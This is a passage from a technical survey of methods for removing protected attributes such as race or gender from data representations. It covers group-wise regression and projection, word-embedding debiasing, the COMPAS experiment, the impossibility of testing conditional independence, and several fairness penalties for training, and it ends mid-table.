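A developer needs to know that the members of a group share a value of z, but doesn't need to know the value. The groups don't have to include every sample. A few pairs of words, such as "waiter" and "waitress" or "king" and "queen", can be enough to remove the protected attribute from a whole vocabulary, because A is, by assumption, the same for every sample.

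Bower and colleagues stress that similarity in r does not define the groups. Matching people on r would hide the effect of a on r, which the developer wants to measure. If a raises r, a person with a = 1 will tend to have a lower z than a person with a = 0 and the same r.

### Subtraction when the protected attribute is known

If the data include a, the procedure has three steps:

1. Within each homogeneous group, subtract the group's average from r and from a.
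2. Pool the centred values from all the groups and regress r̃ on ã by least squares. The coefficients are the estimate Â.
3. Replace everyone's representation with r′ = r − Âa, including people who belong to no homogeneous group.

When a is a single number, the second step reduces to Â = Σãr̃ / Σã², calculated separately for each component of r. An ordinary regression of r on a with an indicator for each homogeneous group gives the same coefficient on a. If a is 0 or 1, Â is a weighted average of the gaps in mean r within the groups. A group of n people, of whom a share p have a = 1, gets a weight proportional to n·p(1 − p), so a group whose members all have the same value of a has no influence.

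The third step requires the protected attribute of every person whose data the developer wants to clean, including future applicants. It also gives different cleaned representations to two people with identical records but different races. An organisation that is not allowed to collect data on race, or to use it in this way, cannot apply the procedure.

Even if the model is wrong, least squares makes the sum of ã(r̃ − Âã) over all the groups equal to zero, so the covariance between r′ and a within the groups is zero on average. This is zero expected conditional covariance, with homogeneous groups in place of strata. The covariance is zero in every stratum only if a has the same effect in each, as the model assumes. If machismatics and social warfare, the two imaginary departments with opposite biases, were the homogeneous groups, their covariances of +0.083 and −0.083 would cancel. Â would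 then be zero, and the procedure would change no admission decisions. Estimating a separate effect for each department would remove both biases, but only because everyone's department is known. When z is unobserved, the developer cannot tell which estimate to use for a person outside the groups.

### What happens when the groups are not exact

Bower and colleagues' first proposition gives the error in Â. For a single-number attribute, it follows from putting the centred model into the formula for Â:

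Â = A + Bδ + Σãẽ / Σã², where δ = Σãz̃ / Σã²

The last term comes from noise, which averages zero given a and z. The term Bδ is bias, where δ is the slope from regressing z on a within the groups. When a is 0 or 1, δ is the average gap in z between people with a = 1 and people with a = 0 whom the developer treats as alike. If the groups are exact, δ is zero and Â is unbiased.

In the running example, suppose z is on average 0.2 higher for people with a = 1 than for people with a = 0 within the homogeneous groups. The estimate is then 2 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6, and subtracting it removes too much.

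| What the developer subtracts | Gap left among people with the same z | Gap left in overall averages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 3.5a, from pooled regression | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2a, from exact groups | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2.6a, from groups whose z differs by 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

When the groups are exactly homogeneous in z, the averages still differ by 1.5 points, all because of z. When a gap of δ in z remains within the groups, the procedure leaves a difference of −3δ within strata. If the groups are no more homogeneous than the whole population, δ is 0.5 and the result is the same as with pooled regression. If δ is negative, the procedure removes too little.

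More data reduce the standard error of Â but not its bias. With noise of variance 1 and 100 people in each group, divided equally between a = 0 and a = 1, the standard error is 0.2. With 10,000 people it is 0.02, but the bias of 0.6 remains. Adding people can even increase the bias if the developer finds them by relaxing the definition of a group. The paper's abstract describes the regression as more statistically efficient than known approaches, but the paper does not compare the regression's variance with that of any other method.

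The second proposition gives the covariance that remains after the subtraction. Suppose that the developer estimates Â on one set of people and applies it to others. For a person in the second set, r′ = (A − Â)a + Bz + e. Within a stratum Bz is constant, and the noise has no covariance with a, so:

Cov(r′, a | z) = (A − Â) · Var(a | z)

Averaged over the noise in Â, this is −Bδ · Var(a | z). In a stratum with equal numbers in each group, Var(a | z) is 0.25, so the inexact groups in the example leave a covariance of −0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15. (The proposition as printed lacks a transpose and does not define its centred matrices, but this is the result that the model implies.)

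With exact groups, the covariance is zero only in this average sense. Any single estimate of A will be slightly off, and that error stays in every cleaned representation. The paper also assumes that a is normally distributed, which race cannot be, but neither derivation above requires this assumption.

### When subtraction gives full conditional parity

Subtracting the true Aa leaves Bz + e, which satisfies conditional parity in full as long as the noise e does not vary with a among people who share a value of z. The noise can vary with z.

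The first-order guarantee is weaker than conditional parity when the noise varies with a. Suppose a test measures ability less precisely in group a = 1 than in group a = 0. The noise is normal in both groups, with a standard deviation of 2 in group a = 1 and 1 in group a = 0. Subtracting 2a still gives the groups equal averages in every stratum, so the conditional covariance is zero. But 15.9% of group a = 1 will score more than two points above the stratum average, compared with 2.3% of group a = 0.

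The effect of a small error in Â also depends on the kind of data. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the leftover gap of 0.6 in the example gives a total variation distance of about 0.24 between the groups. For a yes-or-no feature, any shift separates the groups completely, as in the felony-charge example.

### Projection when the protected attribute is unknown

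Sometimes the data do not include a. No dataset records how strongly each word in a vocabulary is associated with gender, for example. Â is then out of reach, but a developer can still look for the directions in which a moves the representation and delete those:

1. Within each homogeneous group, subtract the group's average from r.
2. Find the k directions that account for most of the variation in the centred representations, where k is the assumed number of protected attributes.
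3. Project every representation onto the space at right angles to those directions.

For a single unit direction u, the last step is r′ = r − (r·u)u. In general it is r′ = (I − P)r, where P is the projection onto the column space of A. Since (I − P)A = 0, the cleaned representation is (I − P)(Bz + e). This removes the a term without requiring measurements of a. The cleaned representation r′ satisfies conditional uncorrelatedness if the noise e is uncorrelated with a given z, and conditional parity if e is independent of a given z.

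Projection discards more than subtraction does. Suppose that r has two components:

r₁ = 2a + 3z + noise
r₂ = z + noise

Only r₁ depends on a, so projection sets r₁ to zero for everyone and keeps r₂. Subtraction with the correct A also keeps 3z + noise in r₁. If r₁ were the only component, projection would leave nothing. More generally, Bower and colleagues point out that projection leaves only noise if z affects r only along directions that a also affects. But projection never requires the developer to know a new applicant's protected attribute, and it gives two people with the same r the same r′.

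#### Finding the right direction

The direction that varies most within groups may not be the one that a affects. In the two-component example, if each group is evenly divided between a = 0 and a = 1, a adds 2² × 0.25 = 1 to the variance of r₁. Suppose the groups are exact and the noise has a variance of 1 in r₁ and 5 in r₂. The centred r₁ then has a variance of 2 and the centred r₂ a variance of 5, so the second step picks r₂. The developer therefore deletes r₂, even though a affects only r₁.

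Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, bound the error for inexact groups, on the assumption that the noise is equally large in every direction and that a and z vary independently within the groups. Let ρ be the smallest variance that the protected attributes produce along any of their directions, divided by the largest variance from everything else. The error in the estimated projection is at most

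1/(ρ − 1)

plus a term for sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If ρ is 11, the first term is 0.1. If ρ is 2, it is 1, which is uninformative because two projections can never differ by more than 1 on this scale. Groups therefore have to be alike enough in z for the protected attribute to dominate what variation is left. The assumption of independence is also a strong one. If z differs systematically with a inside the groups, as in the example with a gap of 0.2, the direction itself will tilt towards the effect of z.

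#### Word embeddings

The projection predates the model that Bower and colleagues use to justify it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied it to the Google News embedding, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. They chose ten pairs of words whose meanings differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", so each pair is a homogeneous group with two members.

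The differences within the pairs are not parallel, partly because words have several senses, as when one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. But a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, far more than it would for ten random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as the gender direction and removed it from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", then rescaled each vector to length 1. Words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component. They then made every neutral word equidistant from the two words in a pair, so that "babysit" is no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

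To test the result, they generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" from the embedding and had ten crowd workers judge each one. The share that at least half the workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. For example, the original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the cleaned one with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point. These tests concern particular associations and do not establish whether a probe could still recover gender from the cleaned vectors.

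Bower and colleagues show that under their model the projection makes the representation conditionally uncorrelated with a. This result doesn't cover rescaling to length 1, which is a nonlinear function of r′. Rescaling preserves conditional parity, but it can make a zero covariance nonzero, for example when the groups' vectors have different lengths within a stratum.

#### The Gaussian case

Ritov and colleagues had already given the same projection a stronger justification, under a stronger assumption. They take r, a and z to be jointly Gaussian and write r as a linear function of a and z plus a remainder whose average is zero given both. For Gaussian variables, such a remainder is independent of a and z. Removing the directions in which a moves r therefore gives

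r′ = (I − P)r, with r′ ⊥ a | z

(The paper swaps the letters for the two sets of coefficients between one equation and the next, but P has to come from the coefficients of a.) To estimate the directions, the paper suggests choosing feature vectors that are similar in z and computing their principal components, which it describes as essentially what Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

The two papers thus reach different conclusions about the same operation because they assume different things about the noise.

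### The reoffending experiment

Bower and colleagues tested the subtraction, but not the projection, on the records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS. They kept only black and white defendants. They put everyone who did not reoffend within two years in one homogeneous group, and grouped those who did by the degree of felony or misdemeanour in the new charge. They reasoned that people who go on to commit similar crimes, or none, have a similar propensity to offend whatever their race.

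They estimated Â on one part of the data, trained a logistic regression on a second, tested it on a third, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. A score above the 50th percentile counted as medium risk and one above the 80th as high risk, following the COMPAS developer's categories. A false positive is a person the model flags who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a person who reoffends but was not flagged.

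| Cutoff and race | False positives, raw | False positives, cleaned | False negatives, raw | False negatives, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile, white | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 50th percentile, black | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 80th percentile, white | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 80th percentile, black | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The paper prints the two false-positive rates after cleaning at the 80th percentile as 0.9, which must be a misprint for 0.09. A rule that flags a fifth of all defendants cannot flag 90% of those who do not reoffend, because they make up about half the sample. The overall rates in the same table, 0.8 and 0.9, also make sense only as 0.08 and 0.09. At the 50th percentile, the paper gives an overall false-positive rate of 0.4 after cleaning, but the rates for the two races imply about 0.34.

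At the higher cutoff, the method eliminated the gap in false positives and reduced the gap in false negatives from 19 percentage points to 4. At the lower cutoff, it reduced the gap in false negatives from 27 points to 4 but reversed the gap in false positives. Black defendants who did not reoffend had been 18 points more likely than white ones to be flagged, and afterwards they were 15 points less likely. Bower and colleagues acknowledge that the disparity now disadvantaged white defendants.

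Accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 65% at the lower cutoff and from 61% to 60% at the higher one. COMPAS scored 65% and 61% at the same cutoffs.

One possible reason for the reversal is that counts of earlier offences have long tails. Suppose that, in one homogeneous group, white defendants have 0 or 2 earlier charges, equally often, and black defendants have 0 or 6. The averages are 1 and 3, so the method subtracts 2 from every black defendant's count, which leaves −2 or 4. The averages then match, but the distributions still have different shapes, so the cutoff determines which race is flagged more often. A rule that flags any value of 0 or more flags all the white defendants and half the black ones, while a rule that flags values above 3 flags none of the white defendants and half the black ones.

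The groups themselves could also be responsible. If black defendants in a group had a higher average propensity to offend than white defendants in it, the method would have subtracted too much. If police were more likely to catch black offenders, the method would tend to subtract too little, because black defendants without a new charge would more often not have offended at all. Recorded reoffending is an imperfect stand-in for propensity, and the experiment has no independent measure of z to determine the sign of δ.

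For the same reason, the experiment does not test the paper's main theoretical claim, which concerns the covariance between r′ and the protected attribute a, conditional on z. That covariance cannot be calculated without z. The covariances within the recorded groups could have been calculated, but the paper reports only error rates and accuracy. Error rates compare people with the same recorded outcome, so they are closer to a test of equalized odds.

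### Later uses of the model

Two of the original authors soon reused the model for a different purpose. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, wanted a distance between people for individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people. They centre representations within groups of comparable samples, estimate the directions that a affects, and define

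d(r₁, r₂)² = (r₁ − r₂)ᵀ(I − P)(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are now the representations of two people. This is the ordinary squared distance between the projected representations, so two people who differ only along the deleted directions are at distance zero. The homogeneous groups thus supply the distance measure that individual fairness otherwise has to take from experts or regulators.

The training method, SenSR, uses this distance to search for altered versions of each training example that are close to the original but that the model handles badly, and trains the model on those. In one experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a classifier to label words as positive or negative and applied it to people's names, which ought to have no sentiment. They treated thousands of popular baby names from New York City as one homogeneous group and removed 50 directions. The table gives the difference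 in average score between names typical of white and African-American people, and between men's and women's names.

| Method | Race gap | Gender gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.01 | 5.59 | 95% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 6.85 | 4.33 | 94% |
| Projection learned from names | 1.00 | 1.99 | 94% |
| SenSR | 0.30 | 0.19 | 94% |

The choice of group mattered far more here than the decision to project. Projecting with pairs of words that differ in gender did little to reduce the race gap, while using a large set of names removed most of it. SenSR did better still, possibly because its search can also make small changes outside the 50 directions, which discourages the classifier from relying on whatever the projection missed.

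A group can also be too narrow. When Yurochkin and colleagues used only the 94 names in the test, SenSR reduced the race gap further, to 0.11. But the difference in sentiment between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" was 1.11, compared with 0.23 when SenSR learned from the larger set.

Mukherjee and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues and Bower and colleagues as the inspiration for their method. They tested the learned distance on ten known associations in word embeddings. Three were harmless, such as the association of flowers with pleasant words, and seven reflected stereotypes about race, gender or age. With 50 directions learned from 1,200 baby names, five of the seven stereotyped associations were no longer statistically significant, and all three harmless ones remained. After the original word-pair method, all seven stereotyped associations were still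 significant. The association between men and mathematics remained after every method they tried, and they suggest adding a group of gendered terms to the names.

They also warn that the approach suits only some problems. People can readily agree that all names deserve the same treatment, but agreeing on which defendants or borrowers are comparable is harder. For such cases, they propose a second method that learns from people's judgements of individual pairs. It makes less use of large groups but tolerates more variation within them.

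These later papers build on the projection rather than the subtraction, and they find the directions differently on tabular data. For the Adult income data, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict gender from the other features, then removed the direction it used, along with the gender and race features. Changing "husband" to "wife" in a person's record then left the predicted income class unchanged 87% of the time, compared with 85% without the projection and 93% with SenSR. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) formally tested a similar projection. The projection improved individual fairness, but in most repetitions of the experiment the test still rejected the hypothesis that the classifier was fair.

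## Why full conditional independence is hard to verify and to enforce

Regression within homogeneous groups aims only at zero covariance, which is weaker than full conditional parity. Shah and Peters proved that when z is continuous, no test can check for full conditional parity without assumptions about the data.

### The impossibility theorem

A test takes data on n people and either raises an alarm or does not. Its false-alarm rate is how often it raises one when conditional parity holds, and its power is how often it raises one when parity fails. If z is continuous, the theorem is:

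If a test of r ⊥ a | z has a false-alarm rate of at most α for every distribution that satisfies this conditional independence, its power is at most α against every distribution that violates it.

With α = 5%, an auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. This remains true with a larger sample or when every variable is known to be bounded.

Ordinary independence is much easier to test than conditional independence. An auditor can shuffle the values of a among people many times and compare the association between r and a in the real data with the association in the shuffled copies. If r and a are independent, shuffling makes no systematic difference. To test conditional independence, the auditor would have to shuffle only among people with the same z, and when z is continuous, no two people share a value.

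The proof takes any distribution that violates conditional parity and changes it slightly so that it satisfies conditional parity. Suppose z is income, r is a score from 0 to 99, and r depends on a given z. If we replace the cents in each person's income with their score, someone with an income of $41,250 and a score of 58 now has an income of $41,250.58. Everyone with exactly the same income then has the same score, so r cannot vary with a within a stratum, yet no income has changed by as much as a dollar. If a test raised an alarm on 30% of samples from the original distribution, it will do so almost as often on the altered one, provided the change is small enough, and its false-alarm rate will be far above 5%.

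Shah and Peters hide the score in binary digits, as far along the expansion as necessary. They add a little noise to keep the distribution continuous, and consider many ways of hiding the score so that at least one defeats a test with a complicated rule.

A two-valued protected attribute does not avoid the problem, because the proof only requires z to be continuous. The theorem still applies to testing whether r has the same distribution in both groups at each z. The cents could even record the person's group instead of the score, in which case parity would hold trivially because each stratum would contain only one group.

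A valid test has no power even against some violations that are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every distribution that satisfies conditional parity. This is because a mixture of many distributions that satisfy conditional parity can come arbitrarily close to a violation that is far from each of them.

Nobody expects incomes to encode test scores, so an auditor can reasonably rule out distributions in which they do, usually by assuming that r and a vary smoothly with z. The audit's result then depends on that assumption as well as on the data. Knowing the exact conditional distribution of a given z would also make the condition testable, but that distribution is seldom known when a is race or sex.

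### When z has few values

The theorem does not apply when z takes only a few values, because z then has no extra digits that could encode other information. The auditor can shuffle a within each stratum and combine the results.

Checking conditional independence in every stratum takes a lot of data. By a standard calculation, detecting a gap between selection rates of 40% and 60% four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 95 people from each group. Ten yes-or-no permissible attributes define 1,024 strata, so checking them all this way would take nearly 200,000 people, even if they were spread evenly. Real strata are uneven, and even with 12,763 applications to Berkeley, Bickel and colleagues could analyse only 85 of the 101 departments.

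Cutting a continuous attribute into bands gives larger strata but changes the condition being tested. Suppose a lender's score depends only on exact income, so conditional parity holds given income. If men in the $40,000 to $60,000 band earn $2,000 more on average than women in it, their scores will differ within the band, and an auditor with a large enough sample will report a violation.

### The generalised covariance measure

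The theorem also applies to tests of zero conditional covariance, which is a weaker condition than conditional parity. Every distribution with conditional parity has zero conditional covariance, so a test that controls false alarms for every distribution with zero conditional covariance also controls them for every distribution with parity, and is therefore powerless. The advantage of testing covariance is that it requires a simpler assumption.

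Shah and Peters' generalised covariance measure has four steps when r and a are single numbers:

1. Regress r on z by any suitable method, and keep the residuals r − f̂(z).
2. Regress a on z, and keep the residuals a − ĝ(z). If a is 0 or 1, ĝ(z) is the estimated share of group a = 1 at that z.
3. Multiply each person's two residuals to get R.
4. Compute T = √n · mean(R) / SD(R), and raise an alarm if T is more than 1.96 away from zero.

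The average of R estimates the expected conditional covariance, E[Cov(r, a | z)]. If the regressions are accurate enough and conditional parity holds, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

The required accuracy is modest because the main error comes from multiplying the two regressions' errors together. Let M₁ and M₂ be their mean squared errors. The resulting bias in √n · mean(R) is at most

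√n · √(M₁M₂)

so the product M₁M₂ has to shrink faster than 1/n. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 people and residual products that have a standard deviation of 1, mean squared errors of 0.001 could shift T by at most 0.1. Errors of 0.01 could shift it by 1, which would be enough to cause many false alarms.

Dividing by the standard deviation of R also matters. Suppose r and a are each z multiplied by independent noise. They are conditionally independent given z, but both residuals tend to be large when z is far from zero. Common tests of partial correlation assume a different standard deviation, so they give the wrong false-alarm rate. Testing whether the residuals are fully independent can also wrongly reject conditional independence, because their sizes rise and fall together.

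For a representation with many components, Shah and Peters compute T for each pair of component and protected attribute, and take the largest absolute value. They find the threshold by simulating normal variables with the same correlations.

To show what happens when the regressions fail, they simulated data with both r and a equal to exp(−z²/2)·sin(cz) plus independent noise, so conditional parity always holds. A larger c makes the curve oscillate faster. When the regression misses some of the oscillations, the same leftover pattern appears in both sets of residuals and makes them correlated. At each of three sample sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000), some value of c pushed the false-alarm rate above 5%. In simulations with smoother curves and 50 to 400 observations, the measure controlled false alarms once the sample was large enough to estimate the curves. Most of the other tests also detected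 real dependence, but controlled false alarms less well.

The measure cannot detect dependence that leaves the expected conditional covariance at zero, such as the opposite biases in machismatics and social warfare, or scores of ±1 in one group and ±3 in the other. An auditor can also apply it to transformed data, such as r² or whether r exceeds a cutoff, but must choose the transformations without looking at the data, and each one needs its own accurate regression on z.

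### A kernel test of car-insurance prices

Kernel tests check many transformations at once. Ritov and colleagues use one that Kun Zhang and colleagues published in 2012. In effect, its statistic adds up squared covariances:

Σ E[Cov(f(r, z), g(a) | z)]²

The sum covers a set of functions f and g determined by the choice of kernels. Because f can depend on z, opposite biases in different strata do not cancel. With rich enough kernels, the sum is zero exactly when r ⊥ a | z. The auditor reports a violation if the estimated sum is larger than chance would explain.

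The test still depends on a regression on z, here a kernel regression with a smoothness parameter. For any one distribution with conditional parity, the test's false-alarm rate should approach the chosen level as the sample grows. But the sample size needed depends on the distribution, and no sample size is enough for all of them.

Ritov and colleagues applied the test to car-insurance quotes that ProPublica had obtained. All 98,441 quotes are for the same customer profile, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents or violations, who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only the ZIP code and the insurer vary. The permissible attribute is risk, measured by the amount paid out in liability claims in a ZIP code divided by the number of insured cars there. This measure covers all drivers in the ZIP code, because the researchers had no claims data for drivers who fit the profile.

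In California, where the data cover 1,648 ZIP codes, they tested two hypotheses for each insurer:

- H₁: given risk, the quote is independent of the percentage of minority residents.
- H₂: given risk, the quote is independent of whether the state classes the ZIP code as underserved.

California had 145 underserved ZIP codes, defined as those with many uninsured drivers, a below-median income and a population that is at least two-thirds minority.

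| Result at the 5% level | Insurers | p-value for H₁ | p-value for H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rejected | Allstate, Farmers, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide, State Farm, USAA | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Only H₁ rejected | Progressive | < 0.001 | 0.365 |
| Neither rejected | Mercury | 0.925 | 0.648 |
| Neither rejected | Berkshire Hathaway | 0.488 | 0.456 |

The test rejected H₁ for seven of the nine insurers and H₂ for six. Ritov and colleagues also tested H₁ for 15 insurers in Illinois outside Chicago and eight in Texas, and every p-value was below 0.001.

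Progressive's quotes depended on the percentage of minority residents but not detectably on underserved status. Ritov and colleagues replaced underserved status with an indicator for whether the minority share exceeded a threshold, and tried nine thresholds from 10% to 90%. The p-value was below 0.05 only at 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%. Turning a continuous attribute into a yes-or-no one can therefore hide price differences among areas on the same side of the threshold.

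These p-values do not measure the size or direction of a difference. A low value means that quotes vary with the minority share in some way, possibly with lower prices in minority areas. The calculation also treats ZIP codes as independent observations. Neighbouring ZIP codes often have similar prices and populations, so this assumption can make the p-values too small.

Ritov and colleagues also estimated the size of the gap for one insurer, Garrison. After adjusting the property-damage premium for risk, they found that white customers paid $1.54 less than predicted on average and minority customers paid $1.65 more. The gap of $3.19 is small compared with the standard deviations of $25.70 and $29.20 within the two groups. The estimate assumes that Garrison insures the same number of cars in every ZIP code, an assumption they call clearly unrealistic.

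They then proposed a correction that shifts part of the cost between ZIP codes and adds a random amount to some premiums. After the correction, both groups' excess premiums had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $29.80. Matching the spread as well as the average made prices less predictable for everyone, and white customers' premiums varied more than before.

### Adversarial penalties

Exact conditional parity is easy to achieve by computing r from z alone, because r is then constant within each stratum. But this discards everything else that helps predict y. In *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024), models that used only the permissible attributes predicted much worse than the others. Most training methods therefore keep the other features and add a penalty for dependence on a.

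An adversarial penalty comes from a second model, the adversary, that tries to recover a while the first model learns to prevent it. Xu and colleagues call their version the Derivable Conditional Fairness Regularizer (DCFR). It aims at r ⊥ a | z by minimising

prediction loss + λ · max Q(h)

Here Q(h) is the expected conditional covariance between a and the adversary's output h(r, z), and a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The developer must also estimate each group's share at each value of z. One regression can estimate these shares even when z is continuous, so the method does not need a separate model for every stratum.

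In practice, the adversary learned poorly with this penalty because its gradients vanished, so Xu and colleagues replaced the adversary's absolute errors with squared ones. The squared penalty is never smaller than the original, because the best original adversary outputs only 0 or 1, and squaring an error of 0 or 1 does not change it. But this upper bound is loose. Under exact parity, the original penalty is zero, while the squared penalty is half its maximum because the best squared-error adversary outputs one half for everyone. Parity still minimises both penalties, but the value of the squared penalty is a poor measure of how much dependence remains.

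Xu and colleagues tested DCFR on three datasets. They used sex and occupation (14 values) as a and z in the Adult income data, sex and education (7 values) in a Dutch census, and race and charge degree (2 values) in the COMPAS data. They compared DCFR with an older adversarial method, which they adapted to condition on z, and measured fairness as the average gap in positive predictions within strata. On COMPAS, DCFR was more accurate at the same level of fairness. On the other two datasets, the methods had similar trade-offs, but DCFR could reach smaller gaps, especially on Adult, which has the most strata. These gaps were measured only for the classifier trained together with r, and a different downstream predictor could have larger ones.

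The penalty can also be small when the dependence is large. The adversary is a neural network with limited training, so it may find less dependence than a better one would. Even with a perfect adversary, the penalty weights each stratum's total variation distance by p(1 − p), where p is the share of group a = 1. The same distance therefore counts about 25 times as much in a stratum with equal groups as in one where a group makes up 1%. In Ghassemi and colleagues' simulated loan applications, a given penalty corresponds to larger disparities as the numbers of men and women become more unequal. They also say that the penalty depends on which group is coded as 1, but p(1 − p) is the same either way. Covariance has the same weighting problem, but with two groups, dividing by p(1 − p) fixes it.

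Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, avoid this factor. Their method, CFAIR, conditions on the outcome, so it aims at r ⊥ a | y, which guarantees equalized odds for any classifier that uses only r. It trains one adversary on people with y = 0 and another on people with y = 1. The objective is

BER(ŷ, y) − λ · [BER(â, a | y = 0) + BER(â, a | y = 1)]

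where â is an adversary's guess and BER, the balanced error rate, is the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. Each adversary tries to make its own error small, while the representation is trained to make it large. The smallest possible balanced error is 1 minus the total variation distance between the groups, whatever their sizes. In practice the method minimises a weighted cross-entropy instead, because error rates are hard to optimise directly.

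Demographic parity limits accuracy, and conditioning on y removes that limit. If r is independent of a, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their rates of y = 1. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so the error rates must sum to about 0.20 or more. The condition r ⊥ a | y allows a perfect predictor.

Using the balanced error rate can lower overall accuracy. Only about a quarter of people in Adult have high incomes, so wrongly predicting a low income counts about three times as much as wrongly predicting a high one. With λ = 1,000, CFAIR almost eliminated the gap in error rates between men and women, which stayed at about 12 percentage points for every other method, but its overall accuracy fell considerably. On COMPAS, where the outcomes and the two racial groups are roughly balanced, CFAIR lost the least accuracy of the fair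 methods. Xu and colleagues also had poor results with CFAIR on Adult, and they noted that extending it to z would require a separate adversary for every stratum. They preferred not to give small groups extra weight because that can make training unstable.

### Kernel penalties

A kernel penalty replaces the adversary with a formula. Pogodin and colleagues call theirs CIRCE. When applied to r, a and z, it aims at r ⊥ a | z. For a two-valued attribute and a batch of m people, it amounts to

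(1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − p̂(zᵢ)) (aⱼ − p̂(zⱼ)) · k(rᵢ, rⱼ) · l(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where p̂(z) is the estimated share of group a = 1 at z, and the kernels k and l measure how similar two people are in r and in z. The penalty is large if people with similar representations and similar permissible attributes tend to belong to the same group more often than p̂ predicts.

The only regression is the one for p̂. It does not involve r, so a developer can fit it once on all the data before training starts. Other kernel penalties also regress functions of r on z, and must repeat this on every batch because r changes during training. According to Pogodin and colleagues, the repeated regressions make those penalties noisier and can make them less effective on complex tasks.

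However, an error in p̂ affects every later step. If p̂ is too low for people with high incomes, the penalty counts part of the relationship between r and income as a relationship between r and a, and training may remove information that z permits. The developer also has to choose the kernels and compare every pair of people in each batch. CIRCE gives no threshold below which the remaining dependence could be due to chance, which Pogodin and colleagues leave to future work.

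### Conditional permutation

The methods of Xu and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues are written for a single binary attribute. To handle several at once, such as race, sex and age, the developer would have to model their joint distribution. *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024) proposes a way around this called FairICP, which aims for equalized odds of the prediction ŷ, ŷ ⊥ a | y.

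FairICP shuffles the protected attributes among people in a way that preserves their relationship with y. A discriminator then tries to tell the real triples (ŷ, a, y) from the shuffled ones (ŷ, ã, y). The predictor minimises

(1 − μ) · prediction loss − μ · discriminator loss

so it learns to make the two kinds of triple indistinguishable. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and fairness.

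The licence example shows how the shuffling works, with z in place of y. In group a = 0, 80% hold a licence, and in group a = 1, 20% do. Take a licence holder from group 0 and someone without a licence from group 1. Given their groups, their licence statuses have probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they exchanged groups, the probability would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the method exchanges them with probability 0.04/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 6%. Two licence holders from different groups exchange with probability one half, because both arrangements are equally likely. Most exchanges therefore happen within a stratum.

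Estimating these probabilities requires only a model of the licence given the group. Even with many protected attributes, the developer predicts a single variable from them, which is an ordinary regression or classification problem. This advantage disappears when there are many permissible attributes, because the developer must then model them jointly.

Lai and Guan prove that equalized odds makes the real and shuffled triples identically distributed. The converse holds approximately, and more closely as the sample grows. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated and real data. The same shuffling also gives a test of equalized odds with a controlled false-alarm rate. This guarantee assumes the auditor knows the distribution of y given a, so it does not contradict Shah and Peters. If the auditor has to estimate that distribution, the false-alarm rate depends on the quality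 of the estimate.

### Penalising the distance between distributions

Ghassemi and colleagues measure disparity directly with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Their FairLeap method computes this distance between the groups' predictions in each stratum and penalises a weighted average of the results. The weights can be equal across strata or larger for strata with more people. The penalty is meant to enforce ŷ ⊥ a | z and works for continuous predictions, but z has to be discrete or cut into bands.

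A second method, FairBiT, moves people's permissible attributes as well as their predictions, and heavily penalises moving anyone between strata. The penalty as defined causes a problem whenever the groups have different distributions of z. In the licence example, matching the groups means moving 60% of one group between strata. The penalty for this includes the difference between the scores of people with and without a licence, even if conditional parity holds exactly. Training can reduce the penalty by making the score less informative about the licence, which pushes the score towards demographic parity.

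In tests on four datasets, both methods generally gave better trade-offs than DCFR, an adversarial method, and a penalty for demographic parity. On every dataset, FairBiT and the equal-weWight version of FairLeap each had at least one setting that no other method beat on both accuracy and fairness. But each achieved this on the measure it was designed to minimise. DCFR did well only on the Law School data, and only on one of the two measures.

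FairBiT's computation grows with the square of the number of people, and FairLeap reduces this by a factor equal to the number of strata. Small strata remain a problem for FairLeap because two small samples from the same distribution usually differ. If a stratum has one man and one woman, the estimated distance is the difference between their predictions, and the penalty pushes the model to remove that difference.

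### Choosing between covariance and a stronger target

Covariance requires far fewer estimates than any of these methods. The regression of Bower and colleagues estimates 300 coefficients for a 300-component representation and two groups. Each coefficient has an explicit formula and a standard error, and the same data always give the same answer. Adversarial training has no such formula, and its result depends on the network, the random starting point and the number of steps. The developer also has to repeat it for each value of λ.

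The methods also need different data:

| Method | Condition | Needed for training | Is a needed for new people? |
|---|---|---|---|
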